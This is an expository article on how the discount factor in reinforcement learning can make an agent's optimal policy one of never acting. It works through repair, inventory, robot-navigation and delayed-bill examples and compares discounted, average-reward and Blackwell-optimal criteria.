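# When discounting makes a reinforcement-learning agent never act

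## The discount factor and what it means never to act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. For most agents, a fixed number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor, shrinks each reward according to how long the agent must wait for it. Designers often choose this number for technical reasons, but it can determine what the agent does. If acting reduces reward now and increases it only later, and the discount factor shrinks the later reward to almost nothing, the best-scoring policy may be never to act. Such an agent has learned correctly, since doing nothing maximises its discounted reward. It may still forgo a great deal of reward over the years, and researchers disagree about whether a shortsighted agent is safer than one that acts or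 only less useful.

### A machine that needs repair

Suppose an agent looks after one machine, which starts out worn. The machine is always either worn or sound, and at each step the agent can leave it alone or repair it. Leaving a worn machine alone gives a reward of 1 per step, and the machine stays worn. A repair gives a reward of −4 for that step and makes the machine sound from the next step on. Leaving a sound machine alone gives a reward of 2 per step, and to keep the arithmetic easy, we assume it never wears out again.

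A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "repair if worn, otherwise leave alone". The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

To compare policies the agent needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The usual one is the discounted return,

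G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. A reward due now counts in full, a reward one step away counts γ times its size, and so on down. Patience and impatience, in what follows, are shorthand for the size of γ and imply nothing about an agent's feelings.

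The shrinkage compounds with each step, so its effect is easy to misjudge. A reward of 10 due in 20 steps is worth 8.18 today at γ = 0.99, 1.22 at γ = 0.9, and about 0.00001 at γ = 0.5.

| Discount factor γ | Worth today of 10 due in 20 steps | 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000095 | 2 | 5 |

The third column gives the common rule of thumb for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. It is also the total discounted value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever, 1 + γ + γ² + …. Aslanides (2016), who built simulated agents for the thesis *AIXIJS*, uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon is the smallest number of steps after which no more than a small share ε of the total discount weight remains. For a constant γ, this is the base-γ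 logarithm of ε, rounded up, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. The last column uses ε = 5%. The two measures differ by a factor of about three at γ = 0.99, so the rule of thumb gives only the order of magnitude of the horizon.

Neither number is a strict cutoff, since a reward beyond the horizon can still outweigh a nearer one if it is large enough. At γ = 0.5, though, a reward 20 steps away has to exceed a million to outweigh a reward of 1 now. No choice of γ below 1 solves the problem for all tasks, because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one.

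### "High discount" and its two meanings

A high discount *factor* means patience, since a γ near 1 preserves most of the value of later rewards, but a high discount *rate* means impatience, since in economics the rate measures how fast value falls with delay. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, converts between the two by setting the rate equal to −ln γ. The rate is about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 and about 0.69 at γ = 0.5.

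Some writers on reinforcement learning call γ itself the "discount rate". Lattimore and Hutter (2011) do this in *Time Consistent Discounting*, so a patient agent there has a high discount rate. The only safe way to tell which meaning is intended is to check the formula. Below, "heavy discounting" always means a low γ, which makes the present count for much more than the future.

The best policy can change more than once as γ rises, so more patience does not always mean more action. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, report a result they credit to a 1966 paper by Smallwood. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible values of γ divide into finitely many intervals, and one policy stays optimal within each. Crossing a boundary can change the optimal policy, and a later crossing can change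 it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a choice between two branches in which the right branch yields rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The discounted return of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is close to zero both when γ is very small, because the 50 is heavily discounted, and when γ is near 1, because the loss nearly cancels the gain. The best policy therefore takes the right branch only for intermediate values of γ and the left branch at both extremes.

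Inaction can also result from either a low or a high γ. When γ is low, the agent can discount a later benefit so heavily that the penalty for acting outweighs it. An agent with a γ near 1 may always prefer to wait one more step if its reward grows as it waits.

### Why designers discount at all

The first reason is that endless sums are hard to compare. Without discounting, the worn machine earns 1 + 1 + 1 + … and the repaired one earns −4 + 2 + 2 + …, and both totals are infinite, although the repaired machine is clearly better to own. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, both sums are finite and the agent can rank them. A task with a fixed end doesn't have this problem. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional for such tasks, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists avoiding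 "discounting bias", the systematic pull towards short-term reward, as an advantage of the fixed-length formulation.

Another way to justify discounting is to treat γ as the probability that the task continues after each step, whatever the agent does. The task then lasts long enough to deliver a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which each step takes a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, so the task lasts about two seconds on average.

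Reading γ as a survival probability does little to justify heavy discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this reading to an industrial process that takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. The matching γ is about 0.999998. An hourly γ of 0.9 would suit equipment that is expected to be scrapped within a day. Dewanto and Gallagher also point out that a constant γ assumes the chance of the process ending does not depend on the state or the action. A worn machine presumably breaks down sooner than a sound one, so a single survival probability would misdescribe the choice the agent faces.

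Convenience in training probably explains more of the discount factors in actual use than either argument above. Many methods repeatedly revise an estimate of each state's value. With discounting, each round of exact revision multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the estimates are sure to converge, and they converge faster when γ is low. A low γ also reduces the random noise in some of the estimates that guide learning. When Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, at various discount factors, higher values slowed convergence, but lower ones led to policies that earned less reward per step in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network does the estimating, practitioners often lower γ to make training more stable. According to *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020),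 they do this even when the goal itself calls for no discounting.

Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting, to distinguish it from discounting that reflects something in the problem itself, such as interest rates or a risk of shutdown. The distinction matters to the designer, but it doesn't change the calculation. Whatever the reason for choosing γ = 0.9, the agent's best policy is the one that is best when a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size.

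### Three ways to stand still

The null action is whichever action the designer designates as doing nothing, such as staying in place, waiting, or, in the workshop, leaving the machine alone. It can still have consequences and earn a nonzero reward. The never-act policy takes the null action at every step, including future ones, so an agent that has idled for a thousand steps may or may not be following it.

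An agent may never act for several different reasons. One is that inaction is optimal for its objective. At γ = 0.5, leaving the worn machine alone forever is worth 2, while repairing it at once is worth −4 + 2 = −2, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of the machine and unlimited computing power would leave it alone. At γ = 0.9, leaving it alone is worth 10 and repairing it is worth 14, so the same agent would repair it. (The general condition for inaction appears with the proofs.) More training would not make the idle agent act at γ = 0.5, because its policy is already optimal.

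An agent may also fail to act because it has not learned that acting is better. With γ at 0.99, the repair is worth 194 and neglect only 100. Early in training, the agent tries a repair or two and registers the −4, but it has not yet seen enough of a working machine to learn the repair's later benefits. Its estimate for "repair" drops below its estimate for "leave alone", so it stops repairing and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates the general hazard with a row of gambling machines of unknown odds, where a player who settles too early on a poor machine loses more the longer the game goes on. This inaction is an error by the agent's own standard, and better exploration can correct it. Discounting still matters, because an agent that discounts heavily has less to gain from exploring.

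An agent can also postpone acting forever because it always plans to act one step later. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that counts reward only for the present step and the next, in an environment where the payoff for acting rises a little with each delay. At every step, its best plan is to wait now and act on the next step. When that step comes, it recalculates and reaches the same result, so it never acts and receives zero reward.

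The two-step agent fails because it is not time-consistent, meaning that its later self does not want to carry out the plan its earlier self made. It gives no weight to a reward two steps away, but full weight to the same reward when it is one step away. Discounting by a constant γ per step avoids this problem because the relative worth of two future rewards stays the same as both draw nearer. An agent with a constant discount factor can still be idle because it prefers to be or because it lacks knowledge, but not because its later self abandons the earlier plan.

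The three agents need different remedies. Raising γ may get the first agent to act. Raising γ alone will not work for the second, whose γ was already high enough, and the third needs a different form of discounting. A log of idle steps is not enough to determine which remedy to try.

### The yardsticks

Whether never acting is a good policy depends on the measure of reward, and changing the measure can reverse the ranking of policies. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a small environment that offers three actions at the start. For an agent that looks five steps ahead without discounting, the first action is best, with a total of 6 against 0 for each of the others. With an endless future and γ = 0.9, the second is best, at 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first, but lowering γ to 0.2 makes the first best again. By average reward per step, the third is best, at 11.

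*Discounted value* is the expected discounted return of a policy from a given starting state. The agent ranks policies by this value, which is defined only for a specified γ.

*Long-run reward* is undiscounted and is measured either as a total over many steps or as an average per step. Over an endless run, anything earned or lost in an opening stretch of fixed length has no effect on the average, so two policies that differ only in that stretch have the same average reward. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite, but how close the discount factor must be to 1 depends on the problem.

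*Dominance* compares policies on several criteria at once, without a formula for trading one criterion against another. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A policy is undominated if no alternative dominates it. Whether a policy is dominated depends on the criteria, so a claim about dominance has to state them. For example, a policy can be undominated when the criteria are discounted value from each possible starting state, but dominated when they are undiscounted reward in each environment the agent might face.

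## Proofs that doing nothing can be optimal for an impatient agent

An agent that knows its environment perfectly acts if acting would increase its total discounted reward, and stays idle if acting would reduce it. To simplify the arithmetic, the null action earns no reward in the next few examples, so idling forever is worth zero. Where idling does earn reward, as it did in the workshop, the gains and losses from acting are measured relative to what idling would have earned.

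### From a cost and a delay to a threshold

The simplest case is a single delayed prize. Acting costs c now and brings a reward R after k steps, so it is worth −c + γᵏR, and the agent acts only if

γᵏR > c, which is the same as γ > (c/R)^(1/k).

If acting brings an immediate penalty of 1 and a reward of 10 after 20 steps, the threshold for γ is the twentieth root of 0.1, or about 0.891. At γ = 0.9 the agent values the reward at 1.22 and acts, but at γ = 0.85 it values the reward at 0.39 and does nothing, even though the reward is ten times the penalty. If the reward arrives only half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.923.

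Because the delay is in the exponent, the longest delay worth accepting grows only with the logarithm of the prize. At γ = 0.9, each tenfold increase in the prize adds about 22 steps. A prize of 10 justifies an immediate loss of 1 if it arrives within 21 steps, a prize of 100 within 43, and a prize of a million within 131.

The worn machine in the workshop is a different kind of offer, with one payment and a lasting benefit. Compared with neglect, the repair costs 5 at once and gains 1 per step from the next step on. That stream of gains is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1−γ). The agent repairs only if

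γ/(1−γ) > 5, which means γ > 5/6, or about 0.833.

This is why neglect was the better policy at γ = 0.5 and repair was better at γ = 0.9. If repairing loses c in reward and then gains b per step, it is the better policy when γ exceeds c/(b + c).

Many useful projects bring negative reward for a while before they bring positive reward. Suppose a project gives a reward of −1 per step for n steps and then +1 per step forever. The discounted losses total (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) and the discounted gains total γⁿ/(1−γ), so the gains are larger only if γⁿ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, γ⁶ is 0.531 and γ⁷ is 0.478, so the agent starts the project if n = 6 but not if n = 7, even though the positive reward would continue forever after the seventh step. At γ = 0.99, the largest n the agent accepts is 68.

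| Discount factor γ | Longest wait for a prize of 10 that costs 1 | One-off price must stay below this, for a gain of 1 per step | Longest project that costs 1 per step, then earns 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 steps | 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 9 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 99 | 68 steps |

Whether the agent works on the project depends on how many costly steps remain. Suppose the project has ten steps, γ = 0.9, and the agent keeps any progress it makes. Its optimal policy is to idle when seven or more steps remain and work when six or fewer remain. An agent that starts at the beginning therefore never works on the project, though it would finish the last six steps if someone else completed the first four.

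Acting can also mean giving up rewards the agent already receives. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) covers this case in a proof about reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. These extra rewards can give the agent a reason to stop short of the goal and stay there. Suppose each step in the goal region gives a reward of 1 and each step elsewhere gives at most Δ. Stopping short is then worth at most Δ/(1−γ), while going straight to the goal, arriving at step t₀ and staying there is worth at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1−γ). The agent is therefore sure to go if γ^(t₀−1) > Δ. With t₀ = 21 and a stopping place that gives half as much reward per step as the goal, any γ above 0.966 is enough. If the stopping place gives nine tenths as much, the guarantee requires a γ above about 0.995. For every Δ below 1, some γ below 1 is high enough,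 but the required γ gets closer to 1 as Δ or the distance to the goal increases.

### A firm that never orders stock

These examples have no randomness and hardly any states, but inventory theory has a full proof that one of the thresholds holds in a more realistic model. *Structure of Optimal Policies to Periodic-Review Inventory Models with Convex Costs* (Feinberg and Liang, 2016) studies a firm that faces random demand and decides each period whether to order goods. An order costs a fixed fee plus a price per unit, and the goods arrive immediately. Customers the firm cannot serve wait in a backlog, and the firm pays a penalty for the backlog every period.

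Let p be the price of a unit and k the penalty that one more unit of backlog adds per period when the backlog is already very large. Ordering one unit saves at most k in this period and in every later one, a saving worth k/(1−γ). Feinberg and Liang prove that never ordering is optimal whenever this saving is no larger than the price, which means whenever

γ ≤ 1 − k/p.

With a price of 5 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold for the repair was 5/6 with the same numbers because its benefit began one step after the payment, while the firm's saving begins immediately.

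The theorem is more surprising than the calculation for one unit because customers keep arriving, so a firm that never orders faces a backlog and a penalty that grow without limit. The discounted total cost is still finite, and below the threshold no other policy makes it smaller. The threshold doesn't depend on the fixed fee, since a firm with a large enough backlog can spread the fee over as many units as it likes. The firm doesn't order because each unit, taken alone, fails to earn back its price.

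Above the threshold, the firm waits until stock falls below some lower level and then orders up to a higher one. Feinberg and Liang show that if the business has a known closing date and a unit costs at least as much as one period's penalty k, even a patient firm stops ordering for a fixed number of periods at the end, when too little time remains to recover the price.

### Now or never

If an offer stays the same, an agent that refuses it today will also refuse it tomorrow, which the threshold alone does not show. Let V be the discounted value of acting immediately, including costs. Acting t steps from now is then worth γᵗV today. If V is positive, this is largest at t = 0, so acting now is best. If V is negative, waiting longer makes the loss smaller, but only never acting avoids it entirely, so never acting is best. If V is zero, acting at any time is worth the same as never acting.

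The agent faces the same cost, benefit and γ each day, so it computes the same V. The seven-step project at γ = 0.9 is worth −0.43 today and on every later day. The agent therefore never starts it, just as it would never start a project worth −400.

By a standard theorem, a discounted decision process with finitely many states and actions and no side conditions has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, regardless of time. An agent that waits while an offer stands remains in the same state, so under such a policy it either accepts on the first step or never accepts. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) uses the theorem as a step in a longer proof.

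An agent that declines to act now will never act if the task doesn't change, the agent knows the task correctly, and its discount factor γ is the same at every step. Real tasks often break these conditions. If the penalty for acting shrinks or the reward grows while the agent waits, it may plan to act later. An agent that is still learning may also revise its estimate of V. The requirement of a constant γ excludes cases like Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent.

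### A goal the agent can reach and never does

Robot planners usually describe a task by its costs, such as time or energy, which add up with each step until the robot reaches the goal. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) examine how discounting affects such tasks. They measure performance by "truecost", the undiscounted total in physical units such as seconds, joules or money.

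Their Proposition 3 applies to any map where the goal can be reached at a finite cost but some policy cycles forever without reaching it. For every such map, one can choose positive step costs and a discount factor below 1 so that the best discounted policy never reaches the goal, which makes its undiscounted cost infinite.

The proof compares the discounted cost of circling for ever with that of reaching the goal, both of which are finite. Suppose one round of the cycle takes N steps, with N = 1 if the agent stands still, and has a discounted cost of C. Each further round costs γᴺ times as much as the one before, so circling for ever costs C/(1−γᴺ). The step costs and γ can be chosen so that this is less than the cost of reaching the goal. The best discounted policy must then contain a cycle, and since every step of a cycle has a positive cost, the undiscounted total grows for ever.

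Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0 and the goal is at 5. It can move one position left or right, but moving left at 0 leaves it in place. A step from position x costs x + 1, so each attempt to move left at 0 costs 1, and the final move to the goal costs 5. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 also costs 15 over the first 15 steps, and each further step adds 1.

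With discounting, staying for ever costs 1/(1−γ) and the trip costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. Multiplying out, staying is cheaper when

5γ⁴ < 1 + γ + γ² + γ³,

which holds for every positive γ below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and the trip 11.43. At γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and the trip 13.11. No other way of avoiding the goal can beat staying at 0, because no step away from the goal costs less than 1. Below the threshold, then, the best policy leaves the robot at the start for ever.

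I think the rule of thumb for horizons is useful only if we consider how near the goal is.

The trip takes five steps, and at γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is about ten. The only benefit of arriving is that the robot avoids a cost of 1 per step forever after, which is worth 5.9 after discounting. The trip adds 7.3 in discounted costs compared with staying, so the robot stays put.

The result also depends on where the robot starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot starting at position 1 returns to position 0, because the total discounted penalty is 11 for going back and 11.6 for going on. A robot starting at position 2 heads for the goal, because the penalty is 10.65 for going on and 12.9 for turning back.

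Proposition 3 does not show that discounting spoils any particular task, because its proof relies on choosing the step costs as well as the discount factor. On the six-position line, the robot goes to the goal for any γ above 0.916. A line of eleven positions with the same pattern of costs raises this threshold to about 0.979. Longer lines raise it further, and although it always stays below 1, it eventually exceeds any fixed γ below 1.

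Georgiev and colleagues accept that a carefully chosen discount factor could avoid the problem, but they have little confidence in this remedy. They compare discounting to potential functions, which are artificial slopes that guide a robot towards its goal but can trap it in a dip on the way. They would rather minimise either the true cost, with costs ending at the goal, or the average cost per step.

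### The bill the agent never pays

An impatient agent can also put off a loss. Delay makes the loss grow, but discounting makes it count for less. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the agent should wait as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, because waiting then lowers the discounted loss. If this holds at all times, the agent postpones the loss forever, which they call "ruinous" and compare to runaway debt.

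If a repair bill of 10 grows by 5% a step, paying it after t steps has a discounted cost of 10 × (1.05γ)ᵗ. This cost falls with every step of delay when γ is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. After 20 steps the bill is 26.53, but an agent with γ = 0.9 discounts it to 3.23. After 100 steps the bill is about 1,315, which the same agent discounts to 0.03. An agent with γ = 0.96 would pay the 10 at once.

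Yet a bill that nobody ever pays costs nothing, with or without discounting, so an agent that can put it off forever makes no mistake by doing so. Waiting is harmful only if there is a running loss while the bill is outstanding (the worn machine earns less at every step), a creditor who eventually collects, or some other source of loss. Suppose a collector has a 5% chance of arriving at each step and takes whatever the agent then owes. At γ = 0.9 the agent still waits, because it values the expected discounted loss from waiting at about 4.6, compared with 10 for paying now, even though it eventually pays 210 on average.

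The result is different if the bill's growth speeds up and the agent must pay at some point. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the best time to pay is then when the growth rate reaches the discount rate. If the growth rate starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point per step, an agent with γ = 0.9 pays after about 21 steps, when a bill of 10 has grown to about 30.

Requiring the agent to pay eventually does not cure the postponement of a steadier bill. In an example by Savas and colleagues, an agent can wait for free or make a move that costs 1 and completes its task, and it must complete the task with probability one. Suppose it moves with probability δ at each step. Any δ above zero satisfies the requirement, and the expected discounted cost is

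δ/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.53 for δ = 0.1, 0.09 for δ = 0.01 and 0.01 for δ = 0.001. A smaller δ always lowers the cost, but δ = 0 breaks the rule. No best policy exists, therefore, because every policy can be improved on by one that puts the task off for longer. Savas and colleagues prove that, for any chosen margin, there is always a policy within that margin of the lowest possible cost. In this example, a policy within about 0.01 of the lowest possible cost waits 1,000 steps on average.

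Penalizing the agent for each step of waiting helps only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 0.1 per step leaves the problem in place at any discount factor γ below 0.9, because the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is 0.1/(1−γ), which is then less than the penalty of 1 for moving. Savas and colleagues note that the problem remains when the discount factor is small, but their example, values below 0.1, covers only a small part of this range.

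### When impatience produces action

All these results require acting to incur a penalty before it earns a reward. Without that early penalty, c is zero and the condition for acting, γᵏR > c, holds for any γ above zero, however long the delay. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent with γ = 0 that chooses to stay still and so never reaches the object that would reward it. If moving carries no penalty, that agent is indifferent between moving and staying, and any positive γ would make it move towards the object.

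Acting can still be optimal for an impatient agent when it carries a penalty, as long as idling is penalized at least as much. If every step on the six-position line carried a penalty of 1, whether or not it brought the robot closer, the trip would incur a total penalty of 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. Staying would incur the same five terms plus all the later ones, so the robot would set off at any positive γ. A designer who penalizes only elapsed time therefore avoids this trap, while one who adds a penalty for movement may create it.

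Actions with immediate rewards can make an impatient agent act more often than a patient one. In Feinberg and Liang's model, if a unit of backlog costs more in a single period than a unit of stock, the firm orders at every discount factor, including zero, once its backlog is deep enough. Another example is Tannira and Bettencourt's agent, whose stock of a good multiplies by a factor A each step if left alone and whose reward is the amount it consumes. If γA is below 1, the agent consumes everything immediately. With growth of 5% a step, the threshold for γ is again about 0.952, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would put off the growing repair bill forever but consume all of its stock in the first step.

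The delayed-prize example can be reversed in the same way, so that the agent gains 1 now and loses 10 after 20 steps. The agent accepts if 1 exceeds 10γ²⁰, which is true when γ is below the same threshold of 0.891. An agent with γ = 0.85 therefore accepts this trade, although it would refuse to lose 1 now to gain 10 after 20 steps.

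## What never acting costs in the long run, and why it can remain undominated

Compared with neglect, the workshop repair lowers the reward by 5 once and raises it by 1 on every later step. An agent with γ = 0.8 values those later gains at 4 in total, so it never makes the repair.

The idle agent loses nothing by its own objective, because acting would lower its discounted value by 1. Without discounting, an agent that acts at the first step has a total reward of T − 6 after T steps, while the idle agent has 0. The difference is 94 after 100 steps and 994 after 1,000, and it grows without limit. The average reward per step approaches 1 for the agent that acts and stays at 0 for the idle agent.

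### No discount factor is safe for every task

An agent with γ = 0.99 would accept this offer, but it would refuse to pay 100 for the same income, even though the income makes up for the price by step 101. For any γ below 1, the most the agent will pay for this income is γ/(1−γ). *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) credits Schwartz with the general result that, however close γ is to 1, there are tasks in which standard discounted learning can miss the best long-run policy.

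How much reward the agent forgoes by never acting depends on how the losses from acting are spread over time. If acting brings a single loss c followed by a steady reward, the agent refuses only when that reward is at most c(1−γ)/γ per step. With a loss of 5, it can therefore forgo as much as 1.25 per step at γ = 0.8, but only about 0.05 at γ = 0.99. A designer who knows that no single loss will exceed 5 can limit the forgone reward by raising γ. That doesn't work when the losses are spread over many steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent refuses a project that loses 1 per step for 69 steps and then yields 1 per step forever, so it forgoes 1 per step in the long run.

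### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Ranking policies by average reward per step removes γ from the comparison. Schneckenreither relates the two measures through an expansion by Miller and Veinott, which splits a policy's discounted value into three parts:

g/(1−γ) + h + e

Here g is the average reward per step, the bias h is the total difference between the rewards and that average over the whole run, and e is a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. For the agent that accepts a first reward of −5, g is 1 and h is −6, because the first reward is 6 below the average and all later ones equal it. The remainder is zero, so the value of accepting is exactly 1/(1−γ) − 6. The formula multiplies the average by 5 when γ = 0.8, which is too little to offset the −6, and by 100 when γ = 0.99, which gives a value of 94.

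The same trade-off can mislead an agent that is busy all the time. In an example that Schneckenreither adapts from Mahadevan, an agent repeatedly chooses between two round trips. The printer loop takes 5 steps and earns 5 at the end, and the mail loop takes 10 steps and earns 20 at the end. (Schneckenreither's text gives the mail reward as 10, but only 20 fits the averages and the threshold in the same passage.) The averages are 1 and 2 per step, so the mail loop is clearly better in the long run. The discounted values at the moment of choice are

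printer: 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)  mail: 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

and the mail loop has the higher one only if 3γ⁵ > 1, which means γ above about 0.803. At γ = 0.8 the printer loop is worth 3.05 and the mail loop 3.01. The agent picks the printer loop for an advantage of about 1% and gives up half its long-run reward, earning 1,000 instead of 2,000 over 1,000 steps.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that average reward has its own weakness, which is that it does not account for timing. An agent that idles for 1,000 steps before taking the loss of 5 still averages 1 per step. Schneckenreither gives a smaller example with two loops, one yielding 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1, but the first has a bias of +0.5 and the second −0.5.

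A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, settles such ties. It has the highest average reward, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and the highest bias among policies with that average. It therefore takes the loop that starts with 2. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same property to pick out the shortest policy among those that succeed most often. This requires a γ close enough to 1. Suppose one method takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and another takes 40 steps and always succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success, the agent prefers the reliable method only if γ³⁰ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.9965.

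These long-run measures can lead to strange choices. An agent that maximises average reward would accept a one-off loss of a billion to gain 0.001 per step, since a one-off loss has no effect on the average. The Blackwell-optimal policy would do the same, even though the gains would take a trillion steps to make up the loss.

Minimising average cost does not always make an agent act, either. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and must then repeat the trip. On their six-position line, the trip costs 15 and takes 6 steps including the return, an average of 2.5 per step, while staying at position 0 costs 1 per step. A robot that minimises average cost therefore stays at position 0 unless each arrival brings a bonus of more than 9. On other maps, if the bonus is too large, the robot may switch to a shorter but costlier route to collect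 it more often.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

In theory, a designer could set γ above the threshold at which discounted-optimal policies become Blackwell-optimal, then solve the discounted problem as usual. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study how close to 1 that threshold can be. They assume whole-number rewards of limited size and probabilities with a known common denominator. Some such limit is necessary because raising the price in the offer above can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 1. They also show that the threshold is always a γ at which changing the action in a single state leaves the discounted value unchanged, as with the choice between paying and idling.

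One of their proofs uses a riskier version of "pay 5, then 1 per step". The agent can stay put for 0 or pay, and after each payment a series of chance events must all go right before it reaches the lasting income. If any goes wrong, the agent returns to the start and can pay again or give up. With two states, no chance events and a price of 5, this is the original offer, with its threshold of 5/6. The other rows below apply the proof's formula to a series of fair coin tosses.

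| States | Chance that one payment leads to the income | γ must exceed | 1/(1−γ) at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | certain | 0.833 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 0.988 | 84 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 0.9996 | about 2,570 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.9999996 | about 2.6 million |

With 20 states, the Blackwell-optimal policy is still to keep paying, even though the agent spends 2.6 million on average before the income begins. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) for some tasks with n states and random outcomes, which is about a million for 60 states. The requirement is much milder if nothing is random and the designer only wants the best average reward, since 1/(1−γ) = 8Wn³ is then always enough, where W is the size of the largest reward. For ten states and rewards of up to 5, that is 40,000.

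A γ this high makes the problem harder to solve. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the computation needed to find a discounted-optimal policy grows with 1/(1−γ), and for some model-free methods it grows with the cube of that number. The differences between action values also become small relative to the values themselves. In Schneckenreither's pair of loops, the better action at γ = 0.99 is worth 100.502 and the worse one 100.482, so a small estimation error can reverse the choice. Schneckenreither's algorithm avoids this by estimating the average reward separately and comparing only the remainder. It found the best policy on all three problems in the paper, though these were small.

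### The case for dropping discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that designers should seriously reconsider discounting for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. They start from the usual definition, under which a policy is optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. Large tasks have too many states for that, so the agent relies on a compact approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. One of these policies may have a higher value than another in some states and a lower value in others, and then neither is better under the definition, so there may be no optimal policy among them.

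When neither of two policies dominates the other, they can still be compared by giving each state a weight and adding up the weighted values. Naik and colleagues reject putting all the weight on the starting state, because an agent that runs indefinitely may never return there. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. The weighted sum of discounted values, multiplied by 1−γ, then equals the policy's average reward, whatever γ is.

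For example, at γ = 0.8 the printer loop has a slightly higher value than the mail loop when the agent chooses between them, which is also when it is farthest from the mail reward. Averaged over all the states in each loop, however, the printer loop has a value of 5 and the mail loop 10.

Ordinary discounted learning does not benefit from this equivalence. Q-learning and similar algorithms choose whichever action has the highest estimated value in the current state, so a different γ can still lead to a different policy. Naik and colleagues doubt that raising γ will solve this, because most of these algorithms become unstable as it approaches 1. The γ needed also depends on how long actions take to affect reward, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Naik and colleagues instead recommend algorithms that maximise average reward directly, the first of which Schwartz proposed in 1993.

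The title of their paper claims more than the argument supports. Discounted value from a fixed starting state does give each policy a single number to maximise. The real objection is that this is the wrong number for an agent that runs indefinitely. The problem with approximation has little to do with the idle agent at γ = 0.8, since its two-state task fits easily in a table, but the argument about weights does apply. An agent that acts loses 5 once, in a state it then leaves for good, so weighting states by time spent gives that loss no weight. Under that weighting, acting is worth 5 and idling is worth 0.

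### What it means for idleness to be undominated

A policy can do badly in the long run and still be undominated. Suppose each step's reward is a separate criterion. Idling yields 0, 0, 0, … and acting yields −5, 1, 1, …. Idling is better at the first step and acting is better at every later one, so neither dominates the other. This would still be true if acting lost only 0.01 at the first step and gained a million at every later step.

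A policy that is optimal for some γ strictly between 0 and 1 cannot be dominated step by step. A rival that did at least as well at every step, and better at one, would have a higher discounted value, because every step has a positive weight. An idle agent that has correctly maximised its discounted reward and a Blackwell-optimal agent that acts are therefore both undominated, so this property gives little reason to choose either.

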